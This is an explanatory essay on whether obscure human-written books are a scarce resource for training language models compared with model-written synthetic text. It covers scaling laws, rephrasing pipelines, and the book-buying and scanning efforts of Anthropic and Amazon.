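# Are rare and obscure human-written books a scarce resource for training language models, compared with synthetic data?

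## How models learn from text and what "scarce" can mean

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, and developers train it on an enormous amount of writing. They now disagree about how much more human writing they need. Some are buying printed books to scan, and 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* quotes one supplier's pitch that the "world's best AI training data is sitting on a shelf". But in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) argues that developers already build the leading systems with cheap text written by models.

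### Tokens and pretraining

A model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters that often occur together. A common word is usually one token, and a longer word may be several. *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (Tarkowski, Keller and colleagues, 2024) splits "incompetence" into three tokens and a 252-character passage into 57. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word, so a 900-page book of 400,000 words is about 530,000 tokens. Developers cut such a book into pieces and shuffle them, so a model may be trained on part of chapter 9 long before chapter 1. The book makes about 130 pieces of 4,096 tokens each, a common length in research runs.

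Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. It starts with a model whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program checks the probability of the token that the author actually wrote, then adjusts the parameters to make that probability slightly higher. It does this over trillions of tokens. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and solve problems, but most of what the model knows comes from pretraining, and the later stages let it use that knowledge (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The argument about books is therefore mostly about pretraining.

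### Loss and bits per byte

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If that was 25%, the loss on this token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, or about 1.39. At 50% it would be 0.69, and at 1% it would be 4.61. The average over all the tokens of a test text is the model's loss on that text. (Perplexity, a term that turns up in the same discussions, is the same quantity on another scale.)

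Models cut text into tokens differently, so loss per token is a poor way to compare them. Bits per byte avoids this problem. If a model assigns the word "chocolate" a probability of 25%, its loss on that word is 2 bits, using base-2 logarithms. The word and the space before it take up 10 bytes, so the loss is 0.2 bits per byte. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, measured 0.60 for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on news articles that appeared after its release. The figure for the compression program gzip was 3.03 on the same articles. On James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, Qwen3-14B's figure was 1.87, about three times as high as on the news articles. Bits per byte doesn't measure how useful a text is for training, because a page of random letters would have an even higher figure and a model would learn nothing from it.

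Loss is also not the same as ability, though the two have tended to move together. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (November 2026) proposed loss as a common measure for the industry and published OpenAI's loss figures on the company's private code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated from those figures, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. So any shortage of text has not stopped pretraining from improving, at least on code, though code is a poor proxy for what a book the model hasn't trained on might add.

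### Epochs and ablations

An epoch is one full pass over a body of text. A developer who trains a model for three epochs on 5 billion tokens has trained it on 15 billion tokens in total, but on only 5 billion tokens of distinct text. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same 5 billion tokens of educational web pages and found that the loss got worse beyond three epochs.

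An ablation is an experiment that trains the same model with and without one ingredient. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports dozens of ablations, each training a model of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Trained only on web pages that a classifier had rated as educational, the model averaged 11.82 out of 100 over twelve tests. When half of those tokens were replaced with mathematical word problems that another model had written from the same kind of page, it averaged 15.31. Nothing else changed, so the difference comes from the text. The size of the gain depends on the baseline, since the model averaged 13.77 when trained on the best human-written collection they tried.

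### Why more computing needs more text

The standard scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because it couldn't know, for example, whether a stranger likes chocolate or cheese. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A, B, a and b are constants from the fit. Both extra losses shrink as N and D grow, but more and more slowly.

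The original constants were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph and found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. Their corrected equation is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. It gives the following values for some example sizes.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss, including E |
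|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to trade model size (N) against the amount of training text (D). Hoffmann and colleagues compared two models, Gopher and Chinchilla, that took about the same amount of computation to train. Chinchilla is a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. Small differences in loss can matter. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, yet it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

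The last two rows each use a hundred times as much computing as Chinchilla. Using all of it for a bigger model leaves the text term unchanged and gives a loss of 1.909. Even an infinitely large model would get no lower than 1.892 on 1.4 trillion tokens. A model ten times Chinchilla's size, trained on ten times the text, gets below that. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, it is best to increase model size and text in about equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter, so a hundredfold increase in computing goes with a tenfold increase in text. They estimate that a model of 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens, one of 1 trillion needs 21 trillion, and one of 10 trillion needs 216 trillion. Tramel puts the filtered public web at about 15 trillion tokens.

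In practice, developers train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run for millions of users, which further increases the demand for text.

The formula's D counts every token equally, whether it comes from a recipe page or the only monograph on a subject, and this limitation matters a great deal for books. The formula also assumes that no text is repeated, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on less than one full pass through the data. Roberts and colleagues keep the terms for model size and amount of text, let E vary with the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and add a penalty for repetition. Neither formula has a term for how obscure a text is.

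### Two kinds of synthetic text

Synthetic text is text that one language model writes and developers use to train another. People often treat its two kinds as one, but the kinds differ greatly in how much they depend on human writing.

The first is rephrasing, in which a developer gives a model an existing document, the seed text, and asks it to turn the text into, for example, a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. The original sentence in Tramel's example includes "In 2019, California generated about 285 TWh of electricity" and gives the solar share as nearly a fifth. The rephrased sentence gives the same facts in new words, beginning "California's grid produced roughly 285 terawatt-hours in 2019" and putting the solar share close to 20%.

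The second kind starts from a topic or a prompt alone. A model asked for a textbook paragraph on electricity in California, without a source document, might write, "California gets a growing share of its electricity from the sun." That's true, but it leaves out the figure of 285, which the model could have supplied only if it had already learned it. It probably has learned that figure. But for a flood recorded only in one parish history, it has nothing to draw on, so any date it gives is a guess.

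Microsoft's early Phi models relied on this second kind, in the form of synthetic textbooks, and the open dataset Cosmopedia was an attempt to reproduce the approach. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, Cosmopedia scored 10.33, against 13.54 for a dataset of rephrased web pages, so a result about one kind doesn't carry over to the other. The two kinds overlap a little, as in an NVIDIA recipe Tramel describes, where a model answers a question inspired by a scientific passage without seeing the passage. Rephrasing still always needs a source text, so it can stretch the supply of human text but cannot replace it.

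### What "scarce" can mean

People who call text scarce may mean that little of it exists. They may mean that plenty exists but a developer would have to spend a lot, or break the law, to get it. Or they may mean, as an economist would, that one more unit of it would improve a model a lot.

Cost can matter even for old text. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI needs more data. Will library stacks be their next frontier?* describes the great labour the Boston Public Library has needed to scan and curate the dozens of French-language newspapers that Quebec emigrants read in New England a century ago. Most books have not been digitized either. Google spent an estimated $400 million to scan about 25 million of them, or $16 a book, and a university group that wants millions of books could not afford that price.

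Copyright can keep books out of training data even when a company is willing to pay for them. Most books still in copyright are out of print, and no official registry lists who owns the rights, so Tarkowski and colleagues concluded in 2024 that there may be no way to license the vast majority of them. This barrier matters less now, at least in the United States. Sataua (2026) reports in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam'* that a federal judge has since ruled that training on legally purchased books is fair use. On that reasoning, a company can buy a second-hand copy and scan it without finding the rights owner, although this rests on one ruling in a case that later settled.

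Whether acquiring more books is worthwhile depends on the third meaning, and the scaling law allows a rough calculation. Suppose a developer who already has 14 trillion tokens for the 700-billion-parameter model in the table adds a million new books of 100,000 words each. That is about 133 billion tokens, or just under 1% more text. The corrected formula predicts that loss will fall by about 0.0001, less than 1/200 of the drop from Gopher to Chinchilla. So if a token from a book is worth no more than an average token, a million books hardly matter to a developer of that size. The case for buying them depends on their tokens being worth much more than average, at least for some abilities. The formula can't be used to test this because it treats all tokens alike.

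A text can be scarce in one sense but not the other. A tram company's last surviving ledger of ticket numbers is as scarce as text can be in the first sense, but it is nearly useless for training. Mathematical word problems are the reverse case. They gave the largest gain of the four new formats that Niklaus and colleagues tried, and a model can write as many as needed.

### Which books are rare

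"Rare book" also has several meanings. To a dealer it means a book valued for its age, binding or edition. A First Folio of Shakespeare is rare in this sense, though anyone can read the plays free online. To a librarian it may mean a title with few surviving copies, which could be a worthless pamphlet. Because a model learns only from the text, the meaning that matters most for training is a title whose text is not online, however many printed copies exist.

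News coverage has mixed up these meanings of "rare". In August 2026, *Why tech companies are buying up tons of rare old books* (Ryan, Summers and Yu, 2026) covered a shipment of rare books that ended up at an Amazon AI training warehouse. But the list of 3,001 titles that a buyer sent to Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian dealer in Haarlem, consisted mostly of academic books from 2020 and 2021, which are not collectors' items. Anthropic, which bought and scanned millions of printed books, says that it does not acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian ones. That statement and the reports of AI companies buying rare books can both be true, because an ordinary paperback on port management may be rare in the sense that matters for training.

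The useful category is therefore obscure text, meaning text that few people have read or cited and that has few or no copies online, regardless of the physical book's price. Absence from the web is only a rough guide to whether a developer already has the text, which is what matters. Google has scanned about 40 million books, so a book that appears nowhere on the web could be new to a small laboratory but have been on Google's servers for fifteen years.

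## The case for human-written books as a scarce resource

Some librarians, booksellers and AI developers regard printed books as the best large body of text that models have not yet learned from. They argue that much printed text is not online, and that books are better edited than web pages and develop a subject at greater length. They also argue that print from before late 2022 contains no chatbot output, and that a model generating synthetic data cannot include facts it never learned.

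### The argument for books

Cohen and Hansen (2024), in *Books are Big AI's Achilles' Heel*, made the case on behalf of libraries. Dan Cohen is a librarian, and Dave Hansen directs the Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for writers who want their work to circulate widely. They pointed out that well over 100 million books have been published since the invention of printing, while AI companies have been collecting text from online forums, YouTube subtitles and Google Docs. In their view, books have "exceptional editorial quality" on average, cover a wide range of subjects and styles, and can carry a complicated argument from beginning to end. They also expected models trained on books to make fewer false statements, but cited no experiment.

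Editing matters because pretraining teaches a model to imitate its training text, including the mistakes. A model trained on forum posts becomes good at producing forum posts. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted* that a co-founder of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, expected books to teach a model "how to write well" instead of "low quality internet speak". The length of books is a less certain advantage because it depends on training with longer pieces. A developer who cuts a book into 130 shuffled pieces loses most of its long argument.

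The date of printing matters because nobody can be sure that a person wrote a given web page published since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Maiberg (2026), in *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, gives this as one reason developers want older print, since training on AI-generated text can cause model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy. Old books share this advantage with old web pages, because a copy of the web saved in 2021 is just as free of ChatGPT's output, and anyone can download one from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

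The hardest claim to answer is that rare books contain facts models haven't learned. In *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI*, Brown describes four books he sold to buyers he believes were AI companies. One was a 1975 checklist of the languages of Irian Jaya, in western New Guinea, with maps and a word list. A model can't use general knowledge to work out the word for "water" in one of those languages, or the date of a flood recorded only in one parish history.

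The claim doesn't apply to everything in books. A model can prove a theorem or write an algebra exercise that it has never seen, because both follow from things it has learned. The claim holds for particular facts that nobody could deduce, and perhaps for points of view that few people have put into print. One bookseller told Brown that she hesitated to sell an uncommon work on Chicana anarchism. The buyer would probably destroy the book, but keeping it back would leave models slightly more biased toward the mainstream, because they already lean toward whatever their training text repeats most often.

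### Project Panama

Anthropic's book buying is the best documented, because three authors sued the company in 2024. Much of what follows comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). The rest comes mainly from documents that a judge unsealed in January 2026 and the Washington Post examined. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) reprints part of the Post's account.

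The company first downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, mostly from two online pirate libraries. It then grew uneasy about the legal risk, but by then it was convinced that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey wrote to major publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought printed books in bulk, many of them used.

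In an internal planning document, Anthropic staff described Project Panama as "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world" and added that they did not want the work to become public. Price reports that the company spent tens of millions of dollars in about a year buying and cutting up millions of books. It often bought them in batches of tens of thousands from retailers such as Better World Books and World of Books. Staff also discussed approaching the New York Public Library, or a library that was "chronically underfunded", but it isn't clear whether they did.

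Contractors cut off the books' spines with a hydraulic cutter, ran the loose pages through high-speed scanners and sent the paper for recycling. Each book became a PDF with machine-readable text. Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn't want us to know that they were destroying millions* quotes a proposal to scan between 500,000 and two million books in six months, which is roughly 2,700 to 11,000 a day.

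Anthropic's use of the scans is better evidence of their value than the number it made. Engineers looked at the languages, subjects and authors, picked the sets of books they thought best for training, and tested the effect of using more, fewer or different books. The US District Court order describes two training mixes that included scanned books, each using only a fraction of the available scans. Anthropic kept the rest anyway, since it planned to "store everything forever". The company has therefore measured what books contribute to a model, but the order does not include the results.

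Judge William Alsup, who wrote the order, also said that Anthropic valued books for their well-curated facts, well-organized analysis, captivating stories and, above all, writing that "an editor would approve of". The plaintiffs write commercial novels and narrative non-fiction, which are hardly obscure. His description is good evidence for the claim about editing, but almost none for the claim about facts that survive only in neglected books.

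Alsup also accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books by spending more on staff writers, on engineers to improve bad examples and on extra rounds of training. On that account, books save a developer money but are not indispensable. Neither point was established at trial, though. Alsup had to draw factual inferences in the authors' favor at that stage, and it helped the authors' case to argue both that Anthropic valued their writing highly and that it could have done without it.

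### The ruling on purchased books

In June 2025 Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. He considered the scanning separately. Anthropic had bought each printed copy and was entitled to keep it or dispose of it. Each scan replaced a printed copy that Anthropic had destroyed, so the number of copies did not increase. The scans saved storage space and made the text searchable, and Anthropic did not share them outside the company. Alsup did not extend this reasoning to the pirated library, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case. Brown puts the number of books covered at 500,000, which works out to $3,000 each.

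The ruling gives companies a legal reason to destroy the books they scan. A developer that keeps the original has two copies after paying for one, and would need a somewhat different defense. Cost was also a reason. Brown quotes an internal explanation that Anthropic would cut the books for "cost effective conversion", and he thinks the company could have scanned them intact for "a few extra million". That figure may be too low, because at Google's estimated $16 a book, scanning two million books intact would cost $32 million. This is on the same scale as Project Panama's reported spending and about a fiftieth of the settlement.

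Other courts may disagree with Alsup. Brown counts more than a hundred lawsuits against AI companies and expects the Supreme Court will probably have to settle the copyright questions.

### Amazon's scanning site and the anonymous orders

In 2026, used booksellers around the world began to exchange information about large orders from buyers they could not identify. Dow Jones' *AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind*, a Wall Street Journal report from August, lists names on the orders such as Red Sparrow Project, Blue Finch Project and Green Parrot Project. The buyers wanted dozens or hundreds of books at once on unrelated subjects, and they didn't haggle. A Brooklyn dealer sold titles including *Home Long-Term Oxygen Treatment in Italy* and *Marriage Litigation in Medieval England*.

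Maiberg traced one of these orders for the news site 404 Media. In July 2026 a bookseller received an order for about 1,000 books through Biblio, an online marketplace, and agreed to hide an Apple AirTag in one of them. Maiberg tracked the book by air from California to Milwaukee and then to a distribution warehouse in Kenosha, Wisconsin, where it stayed for about two weeks. A truck then seems to have carried it to an Amazon building in Las Vegas. The building houses a site called VGT3, where workers say they cut the bindings off books and scan the pages. An Amazon spokesperson told Maiberg that the company buys books "to help develop and improve the products and services our customers use". That wording could include AI training but doesn't mention it.

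A seller in the Pacific Northwest told the Journal that she had put trackers in two other shipments. One stopped at an industrial complex in Illinois, at an address matching that of a company with a large book-scanning business. The other passed through Kenosha and a spot beside Amazon facilities in Las Vegas, then ended up in Mexicali, Mexico, where a map shows a recycled-paper plant. Because two sellers' trackers followed much the same route, it is unlikely that 404 Media's book reached Amazon by accident.

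For *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*, Maiberg (2026) interviewed a worker from the site who had seen new books, library discards, boxes from London, many German and Russian books and whole pallets of Japanese ones. Colleagues reportedly scanned each book's barcode to check whether Amazon needed it, and staff set duplicates aside. So Amazon seems to want any text it does not already have, in several languages, rather than books of a particular kind.

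Other buyers are harder to identify. TechSpot reported that a manager at the marketplace Alibris confirmed that "a couple of new bulk buyers" were behind many orders, but did not name them. Swiss and German media linked similar purchases to Zoom Books, a Canadian company, which says the purchases were part of its normal recycling and trading business.

A woman who said she was with 2077AI emailed Pieter de Vries, the Haarlem dealer, to ask for book prices and the cost of shipping to China. According to Sataua, the publishers on her list included Elsevier, Wiley, Routledge and Oxford University Press, and the subjects ranged from business to medicine. De Vries and several other Dutch dealers who received the email took it for spam. She did not mention AI in the email, and 2077AI did not answer Fortune's questions. If the books were for training, their dates make sense, because books from 2020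 and 2021 are among the newest that certainly predate ChatGPT. But academic publishers of this kind usually sell their new titles as e-books too, so the buyer's difficulty was probably getting permission or a good price.

The weakest evidence of demand comes from ISBNdb, which runs a book database. In July 2026 it offered on its website to help AI companies buy between 1,000 and a million printed books. It described books as "curated, peer-reviewed, domain-specific human knowledge", according to 404 Media, and warned customers that "the optics problem is real". The description was marketing, and it was inaccurate, since most books are not peer-reviewed. Nine days after 404 Media's report, ISBNdb announced that it had taken the page down. It called the page "a test of market interest" and, as 404 Media reported, denied that it had ever bought, scanned or sold a book, for AI training or anything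 else. The page is evidence that ISBNdb thought AI developers might pay for books, but not that any of them did.

### What an ISBN filter lets through

Booksellers noticed that the bulk buyers strongly preferred books with an ISBN, the number that identifies each edition. One contributor to a discussion on downtownbrown, Brown's newsletter, wrote that the buyers "only care about ISBNs". A practical reason, according to Dow Jones, is that a company can use the numbers to track what it has already scanned. A pamphlet without an ISBN is much harder to check against a list of millions of titles.

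Publishers started using ISBNs around 1970, so the filter removes almost every copy printed before then. Anthropic's lawyers insisted on a similar limit, defining a book as a written work with a 10- or 13-digit ISBN. Brown concludes that the plan to scan every book in the world really meant scanning most books issued since about 1970.

The filter applies to the edition, though, not the age of the text. Mike Floreani, a Texas lawyer who sells books online, filled bulk orders that included a Victorian novel, presumably in a modern reprint. The filter excludes older writing that nobody has reprinted, such as a parish history from 1890 or a family's privately printed memoir. These books are the most likely to contain facts recorded nowhere else, so the bulk orders mostly miss the texts for which the claim about unlearned facts is strongest.

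Among books with ISBNs, buyers have chosen some very obscure titles. Jessica DuPont of Half Moon Books, in New York State, told Hell Gate that her buyers wanted "obscure academic texts" and, with one exception, did not want special first editions (*The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores*). London dealers told Bright much the same (*Second hand bookdealers report boom in titles 'nobody wanted' to feed A.I*).

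This pattern fits Anthropic's statement that it does not buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books, since an ISBN filter would exclude nearly all antiquarian books. The filter would not exclude newer collectible books. One of the four books Brown sold was a $150 first edition from a Dr. Seuss children's series, the cheapest copy on AbeBooks. Another buyer tried to order a book that Ray Bradbury had inscribed to one of Brown's customers. Neither buyer's identity is known, so these cases don't contradict Anthropic's statement.

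### What the buying says about value

The purchases show that some developers expect to gain from books. They are weak evidence of how large the gain is, because books are cheap compared with training. If a used book costs $20 to buy and scan, a million would cost $20 million. In 2024, Cohen and Hansen put the cost of the latest models at billions of dollars. The books would add 2% to a $1 billion budget, so even a small expected improvement might justify them. The buyers' indifference to price is consistent with this. DuPont raised her prices by 10% and the orders kept coming, bringing her about $38,000 in two months.

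Brown's four books sold for $439 before commission, or about $110 each. A model can generate a book's worth of text for far less. If the buyers were AI developers, they must have expected something from those books that they could not get from the same amount of generated text. This is the best market-based argument that human-written books are a scarce resource, but it rests on a handful of sales and on buyers' expectations, which may be wrong.

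Developers also have reasons besides new text to buy books. Anthropic bought print copies of all nine titles at issue in the lawsuit against it, though it already had pirated copies of six. Those six purchases gave it lawful copies but no new text. Such duplicates may be a much smaller share of all its purchases, because these nine titles came from authors who were suing over piracy. A company that plans to keep everything forever may also buy books in case they prove useful later.

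Brown thinks most of the books Anthropic scanned were common ones from very large sellers. He writes that in the second half of 2025, demand from AI companies outgrew those sellers, and orders began to reach smaller shops. A buyer who works through a list of ISBNs and skips everything already scanned will eventually order books on home oxygen treatment in Italy, because those are the ones left. The odd titles therefore don't show that developers prefer obscure text. The buyer still thinks the remaining books are worth having, but may value each of them less than the books bought earlier.

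DuPont's orders stopped after two months, perhaps because the buyers had bought everything they wanted from her. Demand has continued elsewhere. Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times report from December, describes mass orders in several countries.

### Libraries and last copies

Libraries could supply much of this text without cutting up any books. Google's partner libraries hold copies of the scans Google made of their books, and many have also done their own scanning. Cohen and Hansen proposed that libraries manage a shared training collection for universities, nonprofits and companies of all sizes. They argued that libraries bought the books lawfully and have already worked through many of the copyright questions for nonprofit research. Without a shared collection, only the richest companies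 could get the text, which would strengthen their hold on the industry.

Two years later, *A Framework for Books and AI in the Public Interest* (Cohen, 2026) introduced a detailed plan called the Public Interest Corpus. The plan followed a year-long study, funded by the Mellon Foundation, with workshops for librarians, scholars, authors and publishers. Users would have to identify themselves and work in a secure system with safeguards against copyright infringement. They could use anything from ten books for a course to a very large collection for training a model. The plan is for academic and nonprofit AI development, so it's narrower than the 2024 proposal, and in April 2026 its designers were still working to implement it. It would make book text much less scarce for a university laboratory, but a company like Amazon would presumably still have to buy it.

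The current scanning method has raised fears that a company will pulp the last copy of a book. Derek Walker, who owns McNaughtan's in Edinburgh, told reporters that the loss would be substantial if someone bought the only surviving copy of an 18th-century edition and destroyed it. An ISBN filter makes that case unlikely, since books that old have no ISBN. Recent books with tiny print runs are at greater risk. On downtownbrown, Brown wrote that two of the four books he sold were the only copies on the market. He believes libraries still have almost everything the companies are scanning, but he thinks the many companies now buying could together use up the market supply of tens of thousands of scarce titles, or more. A reader could then find those books only in a library, and a small developer could no longer buy them to scan.

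Other participants in that discussion argued that neglect destroys far more books than AI companies do. Brown's survey of booksellers gives this argument some support. One dealer estimated that 80% of the books sold to bulk buyers had been listed online for 15 or 20 years and would almost certainly have gone to a dumpster or a charity. A South African dealer would otherwise have had to throw out Afrikaans poetry and obscure local histories. The text of such books may survive only as a scan.

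The public may still be unable to read a book after a company scans it. Alsup's ruling depended partly on Anthropic keeping its scans to itself, so a company relying on the same reasoning has a legal incentive to keep its scans private too. If it scanned the last copy of a local history, the text would survive on its servers, but nobody else could read it.

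## The case for text written by models

Many developers doubt that buying more books is the best way to get more training text. They think most human writing is badly suited to teaching a model, and that a capable model can restate it more densely and in many forms. Models can also write out things that people rarely put on paper, such as the steps of a calculation. On this view, books are still useful, but mainly as source material.

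### Books as prompts

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI employee, described his own reading to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that a book is "a set of prompts for me to do synthetic data generation". (A prompt is the text a model is given to respond to.) He said that people gain knowledge from a book by working with its contents, alone or with friends at a book club, whereas a model in pretraining just predicts the next token. He wanted a stage of pretraining in which the model would think through the material and reconcile it with what it already knew, and he said that nothing like this existed.

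Rephrasing existing text, already a common practice, partly answers the objection that a model can't write down a fact it never learned. If a flood is recorded only in one parish history, a developer can put that history in the prompt, and the model can copy the flood's date into a timeline, a quiz or an encyclopedia entry. A model trained on these texts then sees the date several times instead of once. This makes a rare book more useful, but only to a developer who has it.

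Karpathy himself would leave most such facts out of the model. He told Patel that models memorize too much, and that he would prefer a "cognitive core" that keeps the methods of problem-solving and looks up esoteric knowledge when needed. The parish history would then have to be in a searchable library, but not in the training text. If he is right, rare books matter less for pretraining, however good synthetic text becomes. He also warned that a model asked to think about the same chapter ten times gives much the same answer each time, and that a model trained on too much of its own output gets worse.

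### The trouble with human text

Most human text in a training set comes from the web, and much of it is poor. Karpathy said that a random document from a leading lab's pretraining set is "total garbage", such as strings of stock tickers, and that developers have to build very big models to compress it. Patel calculated that a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, can store only about 0.07 bits per token. That leaves little room for a fact that one page mentions in passing. But the amount stored varies widely around that average. Karpathy pointed out in the same conversation that a model can memorize a string of random characters after one or two passes.

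Better text makes training more efficient, at least for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each year. Newer text cut the computing needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12, while newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. But the text improved mainly through wider collection and better filtering of web pages, and Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can expand a collection without harm. They also suspect that clean text matters less for large models, which have spare capacity for low-quality text.

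Filtering also removed about 90% of the original web text from two popular collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, according to *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024). After near-duplicates were removed, FineWeb-Edu had 0.2 trillion tokens and DCLM had 1 trillion. A developer planning a run of 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat even DCLM 15 times. Tramel adds that repetition does more harm in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and now dominate among leading systems. Their performance declines after about two passes, compared with about four for older designs. Instead of repeating text, developers can use models to clean up the bad pages and reword the good ones.

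### From invented textbooks to rewritten web pages

In the first serious attempts at synthetic pretraining, models wrote text without starting from human documents. Microsoft's phi-1 (2023), with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 7 billion tokens of textbook-style material, part of it written by GPT-3.5 and the rest selected from human-written code. It solved 50.6% of the programming problems in the HumanEval test, which Tramel says rivaled models ten times its size. For phi-4 (2024), which has 14 billion parameters, synthetic text made up about 40% of the training mix and came from a stock of about 400 billion tokens. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics.

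Tramel argues that developers can't produce the trillions of tokens that leading models need by inventing textbooks, because nobody can list everything a model ought to know. A developer who tries will miss abilities that users expect but don't ask for. Since the web already contains the knowledge, he says, developers can repackage it instead of inventing new text.

NVIDIA used a model to rewrite web pages on a very large scale for its Nemotron-CC dataset. Su and colleagues started with 99 snapshots of the Common Crawl web archive, taken between 2013 and 2024, and used three classifiers to sort the pages into five levels of quality. Mistral NeMo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, then rewrote pages from the top and bottom levels. The prompt for low-quality pages asked for Wikipedia-style prose, to remove errors and repetition. For high-quality pages, five prompts each produced a different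 kind of text.

| Seed text | Rewritten as | Synthetic tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality pages (403 billion tokens) | Wikipedia-style prose | 336 billion |
| High-quality pages (451 billion tokens) | Questions and answers | 500 billion |
| High-quality pages | Wikipedia-style prose | 373 billion |
| High-quality pages | Textbook-like passages of extracted knowledge | 304 billion |
| High-quality pages | Lists of key information | 203 billion |
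| High-quality pages | Condensed passages | 158 billion |

Nemotron-CC has 4.4 trillion human tokens and 1.9 trillion synthetic ones. NVIDIA trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. The model scored 70.3 on the MMLU exam questions, against 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which trained on the same number of tokens. Its average lead across ten tests was only half a point. The two models also trained on different human text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of rewriting.

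Rewriting high-quality pages produced more than three synthetic tokens for every human-written one. At that rate, a million new books, or about 133 billion tokens, would yield another 450 billion. Together, the books and rewrites would add about 4% to a collection of 14 trillion tokens, compared with just under 1% for the books alone. The rewrites would contain the same facts as the books, so they would be less useful than 450 billion tokens from books the developer had never used.

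The Chinese lab Moonshot used rephrasing instead of repetition when training Kimi K2 (2025). It rewrote fact-rich documents in a range of styles and mathematical ones as study notes. Tramel reports that training once on each of ten rephrasings worked at least as well as training ten times on one rephrasing. Both involve ten passes, so any gain comes from variety. Tramel cites a similar result for little-known facts, in which a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on text produced with varied study techniques such as timelines and mnemonics, recalled the facts as well as a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion.

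The French company Pleias used far less human text for SYNTH (2025), a dataset of 80 billion tokens generated from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. If so few articles could support a good general model, developers would have little reason to buy books. When Niklaus and colleagues trained their 1.2-billion-parameter test model on SYNTH, it averaged 10.03 over the twelve tests, compared with 11.82 when trained on educational web pages. This comparison may disadvantage SYNTH, which Pleias designed for models that reason step by step, but it gives no evidence that 50,000 articles can replace the web.

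### One web page in a pipeline

Niklaus and colleagues used what they had learned to build FinePhrase, an open collection of 486 billion tokens. Readers can follow individual documents in the published samples, such as a web page, archived in May 2013, about Paul Revere Williams, a Black architect in Los Angeles. In 1923 he became the first Black member of the American Institute of Architects, and he went on to design more than 2,500 buildings, including homes for film stars.

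SmolLM2, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, received the page with an instruction to "Rewrite the document as a structured table that organizes the key information" and then add a question and answer. It produced a table titled "Notable Clients of Paul Williams" that listed Frank Sinatra, Lucille Ball, Cary Grant, Ellen DeGeneres and others. Below the table, it asked which celebrities had used his designs in their homes and gave the names as the answer. Three other instructions asked for a tutorial, a list of frequently asked questions and a mathematical word problem.

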